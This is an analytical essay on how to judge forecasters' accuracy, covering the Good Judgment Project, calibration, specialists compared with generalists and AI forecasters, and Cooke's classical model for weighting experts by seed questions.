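Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as people working alone were in the last week. In the middle weeks, they led untrained individuals by 0.20 on this scale, or 0.10 on the single scale, which is ten times the lead used in the sample-size calculation. This helps explain how the Project could pick good forecasters from a single year of 85 questions.

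In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers and colleagues found no evidence that superforecasters regressed to the mean, as expected, in either of two consecutive years. Some individuals did drop back. Kokotajlo, citing Tetlock and Gardner's book, reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between all forecasters' scores in consecutive years was 0.65.

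These two figures are inconsistent if skill alone kept people at the top. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65 from year to year, only about 27% of the top 2% should stay there, though most of the rest should remain well above average. The book may define keeping one's status more loosely, but the gap suggests that something besides lasting skill helped the superforecasters stay at the top.

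The correlation of 0.65 may also overstate how much skill lasts, because many people stayed in the same training or team condition for both years. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) split each season's questions from a later IARPA tournament into an earlier and a later half and compared people's accuracy in the two. Depending on the accuracy measure, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.40 for 326 volunteers in one season and 0.54 to 0.60 for 547 paid online workers in the next. The volunteers answered an average of only 14 questions each, compared with 55 for the paid workers, so luck probably affected the volunteers' results more. Both results are strong evidence that some people are consistently better forecasters than others.

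### Training, teamwork and effort

The random assignment shows how much training and ordinary teamwork helped. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from base rates, average different estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the middle weeks of the second year, it improved the average score of people working alone by about 8%, from 0.39 to 0.36. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found improvements of 6 to 11% in each of the tournament's four years.

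Teamwork helped more, lowering the score of untrained people from 0.39 to 0.32. Team members worked online, mostly under usernames, and could share news and criticise each other's reasoning without having to agree on a forecast. In the first year, the Project also showed some people the spread of other participants' forecasts without letting them talk to each other. These people did better than those who worked entirely alone but worse than the teams, so teams benefit from more than seeing what others think. These results may not carry over to a committee that meets in person, where members have careers and friendships to protect.

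Together, training and teamwork account for a drop from 0.39 to 0.28. The further drop to 0.19 reflects both the superforecasters' ability and whatever they gained from working in elite teams. People weren't randomly assigned to those teams, so we can't separate the two effects using this table.

*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much an invitation to an elite team improves a forecaster's accuracy. It compares people who had just qualified for a team with people who had just missed. The two groups had almost the same record, so luck largely determined who got in. The invitation improved the next year's accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035), roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the field to the 60th percentile.

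The estimate includes people who turned the invitation down, so the benefit of joining was probably larger. It still combines the effects of stronger teammates, the flattering title of superforecaster, and training for new members who hadn't already had it. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't tested how ordinary forecasters would do if given an equally encouraging label.

Superforecasters also put in much more effort than members of regular teams. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6, and answered 95 questions each, against 61. Some of this effort may have been why they qualified, and some may have come from their new teammates. Extra activity doesn't fully explain the benefits of ordinary teams and training, since both still improved accuracy after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how early people first forecast and how often they updated.

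The blog Entropic Thoughts summarises a later analysis that splits the improvements into less bias, better information and less *noise*, meaning random variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. In that analysis, most of the gain from training and teams came from less noise. If that is right, an organisation could improve its forecasts considerably without finding anyone who knows more about the subject.

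The Project's results support both selecting and training forecasters when an employer wants accurate forecasts. A good record predicts future accuracy, but a superforecaster's record is partly due to their team, so one hired to work alone may be less accurate.

### Calibration over three years

Moore and colleagues used data from the tournament's first three years, excluding superforecasters, to compare how confident forecasters were in the outcome they thought most likely with how often it happened. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time.

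| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mainly lowered people's confidence, while teamwork mainly made them more accurate. People were least reliable when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% came true only 84% of the time, and Mellers and colleagues report a figure of about 70% for those made in the first fifth of the time a question was open.

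Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the tournament's volunteers. The gap is partly due to the tournament's shorter-term questions. When Tetlock's experts made short-term forecasts outside their own field, they were overconfident by only about 3 points.

Volunteers in their third year were about as well calibrated as those in their first, even though they had received regular scores. The volunteers were well calibrated from the start and had little room to improve, so the result doesn't show that feedback would be useless to a very overconfident expert.

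These averages rest on hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but one expert's calibration is much harder to measure. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives 20 independent events a 70% chance, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them (50% to 90%) could easily happen. An employer who saw only 10 happen might wrongly conclude that the expert was badly overconfident, and one who saw 18 happen might wrongly conclude that the expert was far too cautious.

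### Getting more from few forecasts

The easiest improvement is to have experts answer the same questions on the same day. In the sample-size calculation, both forecasters faced the same events, so much of their luck cancelled out. With separate sets of equally difficult questions, they would have needed about 3,300 each, instead of 660, for an 80% chance of detecting the lead. The scores of untrained people working alone improved from 0.46 in the first week to 0.26 in the last, so someone who waits can look as good as a superforecaster who answers early.

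If people can't all answer at once, the assessor can adjust for the difficulty of each question and the time left when they answered. Himmelstein and colleagues used volunteers' earlier results to predict their accuracy on later questions. When they scored the earlier results by comparing volunteers within each question, the correlation with later accuracy was 0.28. Adjusting for timing too raised it to 0.36. A more elaborate model, which also allowed for some questions being better measures of skill than others, reached 0.41, but its advantage over the simpler adjustment wasn't statistically significant, so a small organisation can probably do without it.

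Scoring a forecaster's updates yields more information from each question. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of someone who forecasts 60% for 15 days and 85% for the next 15, after which the event happens. On the doubled scale the daily scores are 0.32 and 0.045, which average 0.18. The two scores show how good the first forecast was and how much the update improved on it. But the thirty daily scores are evidence about only one event, and an assessor who counts them as thirty separate tests will be much too sure of the result.

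When an expert's record is short, the number of updates they make helps predict their accuracy. In the volunteers' tournament, until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts people had made predicted their later accuracy better than their scores did. An employer could treat the number of updates as an early sign of diligence, but should keep it out of the score, because experts who know that updates earn credit can make pointless ones.

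The assessor should also pull extreme scores towards the group average, by an amount that depends on the length of the record:

estimated skill = group average + w × (expert's score − group average), where w = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of questions the expert has answered, and k is the variance due to luck on one question divided by the variance in skill between people. The paid workers answered about 27 questions in each half of their season, and the correlation of 0.60 between the halves implies that k was about 18. Candidates for the same expert job probably differ less in skill than those workers did. If the standard deviation of their skill were half as large, k would be four times as large, or about 72.

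| Questions answered | Weight on own score, k = 18 | Weight on own score, k = 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 12% |
| 30 | 63% | 29% |
| 100 | 85% | 58% |

Suppose the group average is 0.20 and a job candidate scores 0.10. With k at 72, the best estimate of the candidate's skill is about 0.19 after ten questions and 0.14 after a hundred. This adjustment also stops a newcomer with five lucky forecasts from outranking someone who has done well for years.

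Every ranking should include its uncertainty. To compare two experts, the assessor takes the difference between their scores on each shared question and averages the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. If one expert leads by 0.02 over 50 questions and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.021. The 95% range for the true lead runs from about −0.02 to +0.06, so either expert could be the better one. Where several questions concern the same crisis, the assessor should average their differences first and count them as one question, which makes the range wider but more accurate. An employer who has to choose before the range narrows can reasonably pick the leader, but shouldn't pay much extra for the lead.

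## How specialists have done since against generalists, models and AI

Tetlock found that specialists forecast about as well as educated outsiders. The Good Judgment Project mostly compared its volunteers with one another and with rival research groups, so the later success of its superforecasters is limited evidence that specialist knowledge adds little, though many people took it as further proof. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, reviewed the studies that compared skilled generalists with experts. Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few, and thought the analysis in them left much to be desired.

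### Superforecasters and American intelligence analysts

The best-known claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information by about 30%. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported a similar figure in November 2013, citing a participant in the project. People later attributed it to a study by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues.

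Goldstein's team compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where American analysts trade on future events and the price serves as the group's probability. Both groups answered the same 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The Project's best method had an average quadratic score of 0.15, which was 34.7% better than the market's 0.23.

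That method used forecasts from both superforecasters and regular volunteers, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the forecasting company Good Judgment. It took the latest forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records and test results, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1.

The final step, pushing the group's forecast closer to 0% or 100%, can improve its score a good deal. Suppose several people hold different pieces of evidence and each gives an event a 70% chance. Their combined evidence may justify 85%. If such events do happen 85% of the time, a group forecast of 70% scores 0.150 on average and one of 85% scores 0.128, where lower is better. That is a 15% improvement without any new evidence.

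Leech and Yagudin argue that much of the Project's lead came from this kind of processing. The Project's prediction market for volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market, while a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several of the Project's other methods came within 2% of it.

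I find this critique convincing as far as it goes. The study shows that a good method of combining volunteers' forecasts beat a thinly traded market of analysts. To show that the volunteers were better forecasters, someone would have to combine the analysts' forecasts in the same way. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer indirect evidence in favor of superforecasters. The following year, a market of only superforecasters was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts, but the analysts weren't part of that comparison.

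It is also unclear how many of the analysts were specialists in what they were forecasting. They chose their own questions, and one reader of Leech and Yagudin's review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. So the study provides little evidence about how well specialists forecast in their own field.

Most analysts write reports and never trade on a market. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the same market with 41 reports on more than 30 regions. The reports used phrases such as "likely", so readers had to estimate the probability each report implied. The market was more accurate, but the reports' scores depended heavily on the reader, with readers' averages ranging from 0.145 to 0.362. Reports scored as more accurate when their readers were better forecasters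 themselves. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, adds that the analysts on the market had volunteered, which probably favoured people who liked forecasting and were good at it.

### Canadian intelligence analysts

The strongest evidence in favour of specialists comes from Mandel and Barnes, who scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. Most of the analysts had postgraduate degrees, and many had worked or travelled in their region. They gave numerical probabilities in internal drafts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

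The average score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for someone who always stated the overall frequency of the events. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Senior analysts did better than junior analysts, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.91, whereas experience hadn't helped in Tetlock's study. With only 15 analysts, though, one or two very good people could account for the difference.

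The result holds even with vague forecasts included. Two outside experts judged what had happened and set aside about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous. Mandel and Barnes put these back with partial outcomes, and also tried counting vaguely worded forecasts as 50%. The average score stayed below 0.10.

A more serious problem is that nobody scored a simple rule on the same events. The analysts wrote their own forecasts, some saying that an event would happen and others that it wouldn't, so someone who always predicted the status quo might also have done well, since coups are rare and governments usually last. Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions explain the results, partly because the analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts. The analysts' discrimination on those was still very good, but we don't know how much of it a no-change rule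 would have matched.

The analysts also worked under different conditions from Tetlock's anonymous volunteers. Managers challenged their forecasts, colleagues commented on them, and senior officials read the reports. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability made the analysts more careful. The scores therefore reflect the organisation's work as well as the analysts' own judgement. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a larger follow-up, translated the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence.

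### Social scientists against simple rules

Social scientists did much worse when researchers gave them a fixed set of questions and a simple rule to beat. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments that the psychologist Igor Grossmann and more than a hundred teams of researchers ran during the pandemic. In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and predicted monthly values for up to twelve American trends over the next year, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party and racial bias. 802 members of the public received the same data and made the same predictions.

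The scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four trends and no better on the other eight. Grossmann and his colleagues also compared the scientists' forecasts with three simple rules, which used the historical average, a random walk from recent values, and a straight trend line. They beat all three rules on only one trend, people's stated views about women and careers.

In the second tournament, 120 teams forecast the next six months with data from the start of the pandemic. They beat all three rules on five of the twelve trends. On political polarisation, however, the trend line's error was about half as large as the scientists'.

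About half the teams of scientists relied on theory or intuition instead of a data model, and in the first tournament these teams did no better than the public. Teams that used past data did better, and simple models did better than complicated ones. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

Teams with a member who had published on the topic were slightly more accurate, but having such a member explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Many teams were forecasting trends outside their speciality, so the average result reflects social scientists in general rather than specialists in their own fields. The test also took place in a very unusual year, when patterns in the earlier data suddenly stopped holding.

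### Experts and superforecasters on AI and climate

A fairer contest between specialists and proven generalists began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

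Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

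The near tie hides a large difference on AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
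| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts were less wrong on all four questions. In 2022 Leech and Yagudin had guessed, with 40% confidence, that expertise might help more in a complex field like machine learning. These results fit that guess, but the four outcomes are all parts of one trend, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Optimism made the experts' forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster change than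 the generalists did. Tetlock's specialists had the same tendency. It makes forecasts more accurate in a field that is moving unusually fast and less accurate in one that isn't, so the AI results alone don't prove that the experts understood AI better.

Even the experts may still be too cautious about AI. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. If the chance were the same every year, that would be only about 6% a year. That looks low, because AI could already solve important open problems in mathematics by August 2026, as the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

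### Where specialists do well

Specialists seem to forecast best when forecasting is a regular part of their job and they soon find out whether they were right. Mandel and Barnes mention weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who are very well calibrated. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained and makes another forecast. Doctors and lawyers make predictions too, but their patients and clients judge them mainly by whether the treatment or the case succeeds. A doctor whose patient recovers has little reason to ask whether the original forecast was too gloomy.

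People who know a subject but lack this practice can be badly wrong. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* asked specialists whether five repeated laboratory studies would confirm the original results, and none of the five did. The specialists' 773 forecasts had an average score of 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Those with identified expertise did worse (0.44) than those with only general expertise (0.38). Five failures out of five are a harsh test of anyone who expected most studies to hold up, but the forecasts show how much the researchers trusted their field's published results.

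Specialists also do better when they know something that a trend line can't capture. This may be why Tetlock's specialists had a lead on questions about nuclear weapons but not on those about borders. The social scientists had theories about polarisation but couldn't use them to predict how far it would move in six months.

In the best study that Leech and Yagudin found, health professionals and skilled forecasters performed about equally on public health questions. They found only one study that compared a combined group of experts with a combined group of forecasters, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. An organisation can therefore expect a specialist with some forecasting practice to do about as well as a good generalist, and perhaps better on subjects where the specialist gets frequent feedback.

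### AI forecasters as a new baseline

A person who wants a forecast can now get one from an AI, as well as from a specialist, a superforecaster or a trend line. AI forecasters are usually general language models running inside a program that makes them search for news, look up base rates and compare several estimates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, citing 212 sources, for $8. A second AI's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. This agreement makes the $8 forecast plausible, but it doesn't show that any of the three is right.

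These systems improved quickly. When *ForecastBench* (2024) began testing AI on 1,000 regularly updated questions about the future, expert forecasters still beat the best model. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best model had a quadratic score of about 0.135 on the main set of questions, but professional forecasters were significantly better. A simple extrapolation in that paper projected that AI would catch up before May 2027.

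In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had matched superforecasters in May on questions from data series, such as share prices and economic indicators. By July the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events.

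"Indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal". It means that the test couldn't rule out equal accuracy, but either side could still be more accurate. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the Institute has to adjust for how hard different questions were at different times, and it says that this adjustment becomes less reliable as the forecasts age. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which removes much of what makes them good. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is consistent with the Project's experiments on teams.

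Good Judgment also suspects some systems of copying the market price. Forecasters can see the current price on the market questions, and forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market questions, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had been shown, and that none, including superforecasters, demonstrably beat it. This doesn't count against AI in particular, but a good score on those questions may reflect the information in the market price more than the forecaster's own knowledge.

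Metaculus has professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. It compares a team of ten professionals, chosen for their records, with a team of the ten best AI systems, known as bots. Its points are based on the logarithmic score multiplied by 100. A 20-point lead is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 61% probability and giving it 50%.

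| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 6.5 |

The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer lead comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. I calculated the last range from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. The professionals' summer lead was equivalent to about a tenth of a percentage point on a 50% forecast. The range still allows a modest real lead for either side, but it excludes a gap close to the one in 2025.

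The choice of AI matters a lot. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, but the best ten almost tied. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, individual professionals held the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots. In the spring 2026 Cup, the best AI came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, de Neufville found a bot in first place and AI systems in five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet.

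Places in the Cup are harder to interpret than Wilson's comparison, because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot, using an ordinary Claude model and a news search, that came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring Cup. That is in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd of the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Leading the whole field is much more impressive than a high percentile. De Neufville still compares these results to exhibition matches. He wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people, and he now thinks it is close. He also works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

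These contests compare AI with skilled generalists, and hardly anyone has run the same test against specialists in their own field. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* found that GPT-4, now a very old model, predicted the results of a large research project about as well as a group of human experts. Since specialists and superforecasters performed about equally well in the 2022 tournament, a good AI system can probably forecast as well as many specialists on short-term questions with plenty of public information. We know much less about how they compare on questions with little public information.

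### What an expert has to add

An expert who is no more accurate than the AI can still be worth consulting if the expert's disagreements with it tend to be in the right direction.

Suppose an AI gives each of ten countries a 30% chance of a coup, and three have one. Its quadratic score is 0.21. A specialist gives four of the countries 80% and the other six 10%. Two of the four have a coup, and so does one of the six. The specialist is overconfident and scores 0.222, slightly worse than the AI. But averaging the two forecasts gives 55% for the four countries and 20% for the six, and the score improves to 0.185. The average does better than the AI alone because it includes the specialist's distinction between riskier and safer countries.

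In general, let a be the AI's forecast, e the expert's and x the outcome, and suppose the ministry moves a fraction w of the way from the AI to the expert. The average improvement in the quadratic score is

2wA − w²B,

where A is the average of (e − a)(x − a) and B is the average of (e − a)². If A is zero or negative, the ministry should ignore the expert's numbers. If A is positive, the best weight is A/B and the improvement is A²/B. In the example A is 0.056 and B is 0.124, so the best weight is 45% and the improvement is 0.025, about the same as from a plain average.

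Ten countries are far too few to show this. If differences like those in the example continued, the ministry would need roughly 360 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It should also test the weight on new questions, because a weight fitted to old questions will look better than it is.

The expert should write down a forecast before seeing the AI's. Otherwise the expert can copy the AI's forecast, make small changes and get an excellent score without adding anything, much as GPT-4.5 could by following market prices. The expert can then see the AI's forecast and revise. Scoring both of the expert's forecasts shows whether the expert knows when to overrule the AI. The questions have to be about the future, since the AI's training data may include the answers to old ones, and the assessor should record which version of the AI produced each forecast.

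A single correct forecast is also weak evidence. Good Judgment points out that before the US Federal Reserve cut rates at its September 2025 meeting, superforecasters held at 100% for a cut, while the market stayed in the low 90s and an AI dipped below 90%. But on the quadratic score, 100% beats 92% by only 0.006, and a forecaster who says 100% too often will eventually lose far more than that. Good Judgment's claim that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Fed's rate decisions is better evidence.

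Some specialists are more useful as a source of facts than as forecasters. An AI can read election results in Amharic in minutes, as de Neufville's company found when forecasting in Ethiopia, but it can't report what an opposition leader told a diplomat over dinner. De Neufville also notes that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that likelihood. A ministry can measure the value of an expert's information by running the AI twice on each question, once with a page of the expert's notes and once without, and comparing the scores.

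## How to score experts when outcomes are late or missing

All these comparisons need outcomes, and a ministry that wants advice about the next 25 years can't wait that long to choose an adviser. Old forecasts are of limited help. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that many long-range forecasts are too imprecise to score, and that others depend on data that may no longer be reliable by the time they fall due. The main substitutes for the missing outcomes are related questions that resolve soon and other people's forecasts of the same event.

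### Accuracy over 25 years

Tetlock's side exercises on nuclear weapons and borders are a rare case where someone waited for the outcomes of long-range forecasts. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list and also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. They gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, spending about a minute on each country. The researchers left out countries such as Iceland, which would have made the test too easy.

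Fifteen participants counted as specialists on nuclear weapons and nine as specialists on borders, based on what they said about their careers and publications. The table shows the quadratic scores Tetlock and colleagues calculated after the 25-year questions resolved.

| Subject and period | Events that happened | Specialists | Non-specialists | Base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
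| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The base-rate rule used hindsight, like the contemporary rule in Tetlock's main study, but the nuclear specialists still beat it easily over 10 and 25 years. Over five years they only tied with it, because just one of the 42 possible events happened, which left little room for anyone to do better than the rule. On questions about borders, specialists and non-specialists were equally accurate, and both groups beat the simple rules.

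When the nuclear specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so their lead didn't come from predicting such declarations more often. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that they also told cases apart almost as well over 25 years as over five. Their AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.97, while the non-specialists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

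All this rests on very few events, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Specialists gave them average 25-year chances of 71% to 75%, and non-specialists gave them 51% to 54%. The published averages imply that about half of the specialists' 25-year lead comes from those three countries, and the rest from lower forecasts for countries that never declared, such as Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%) and Taiwan (1% against 7%). Tetlock's team tested the lead as if 126 combinations of country and period were independent, but anyone who was right about Pakistan in 1997 was right over all three periods at once. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the reported significance suggests.

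The difference between the two subjects still has a plausible explanation. In a commentary on the study, the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so regular that everyone knows them. Building a nuclear bomb takes particular materials, skills and motives, which specialists can track. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring that they had nuclear weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Borders change for many more reasons, and few specialists know Nigeria, Iraq and Canada equally well.

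Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated each group's scores beyond 25 years. They projected that border forecasts would become no better than always saying 50% after a little over 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still beat that standard after 100. They fitted the curves to only three periods, and always saying 50% is a very poor forecast of rare events, so the projection is weak support for trusting anyone's forecast for 2097.

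### Cooke's classical model

An assessor who can't wait for outcomes can ask the expert *seed questions*, whose answers the assessor already knows or will soon learn. The assessor then uses the results to decide how far to trust the expert's other answers. The best-known method of this kind is the *classical model*, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Researchers have used it to advise on nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

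The assessor starts by writing roughly ten seed questions from the expert's own field, most of which usually ask for a quantity. For example, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a study of food-borne illness in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

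For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. There should be a 5% chance that the true value is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. These figures divide the possible values into four bands with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

The assessor then counts how many true values fell in each band and calculates the expert's *statistical accuracy*, which is a measure of calibration. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the formula

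r = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values in band i, and pᵢ is the probability the expert gave to that band. An empty band adds nothing. The larger r is, the worse the match. The statistical accuracy score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an r at least this large through bad luck, which the assessor reads from a standard table (the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom). These are the scores for four possible results on ten questions.

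| True values in each band, lowest to highest | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 0.003 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

The expert in the last row was overconfident, because six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained nine. The expert in the third row had ranges of about the right width but always put the middle figure too low.

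An expert could be perfectly calibrated with ranges too wide to be useful, so the assessor also measures *informativeness*. This is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/wᵢ), where wᵢ is band i's share of the whole range of plausible values. That range covers every expert's figures and the true value, with a margin at each end. If it runs from 0 to 1,000 for the beef question, an expert who answers 100, 200 and 400 scores 0.88, and one who answers 150, 200 and 300 scores 1.48. The true value affects the score only by helping to set the whole range, so an expert can score highly and still be completely wrong.

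Finally, the assessor multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Suppose three experts' answers to the beef question are typical of their answers to all ten.

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 80% |
| B | 0.10 | 1.48 | 0.15 | 20% |
| C | 0.002 | 1.48 | 0.003 | Under 1% |

Expert C can't make up for poor calibration with narrow ranges, because in real panels statistical accuracy varies by factors of thousands, while informativeness seldom varies by more than a factor of three. The assessor gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off, then uses these weights to average the remaining experts' probability distributions for the question that matters. Assessors often choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.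 According to Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

Cooke avoids averaging a score such as the quadratic score because the average can hide bad calibration. If an expert gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses, the average quadratic score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Statistical accuracy would be far lower in the second case.

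### The dispute over performance weights

Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies from 2006 onwards, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts gave probabilities so badly calibrated that they failed a standard statistical test at the 5% level. Most panels still had one or two experts who passed, and the method is meant to identify them.

The main criticism is that weights fitted to the seed questions will naturally look good on those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method would do on questions not used to set the weights. According to Cooke's (2008) reply, Clemen believed that performance weights had no significant advantage over equal weights on such questions.

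Early attempts to test this gave mixed results. Cooke and colleagues later set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies, which would be extremely unlikely if the two methods were equally good. They scored higher because their ranges were narrower, even though their average statistical accuracy was lower (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights). Someone planning for a volcanic eruption could reasonably prefer equal weights, because a range that is too narrow is more dangerous for them than one that is too wide.

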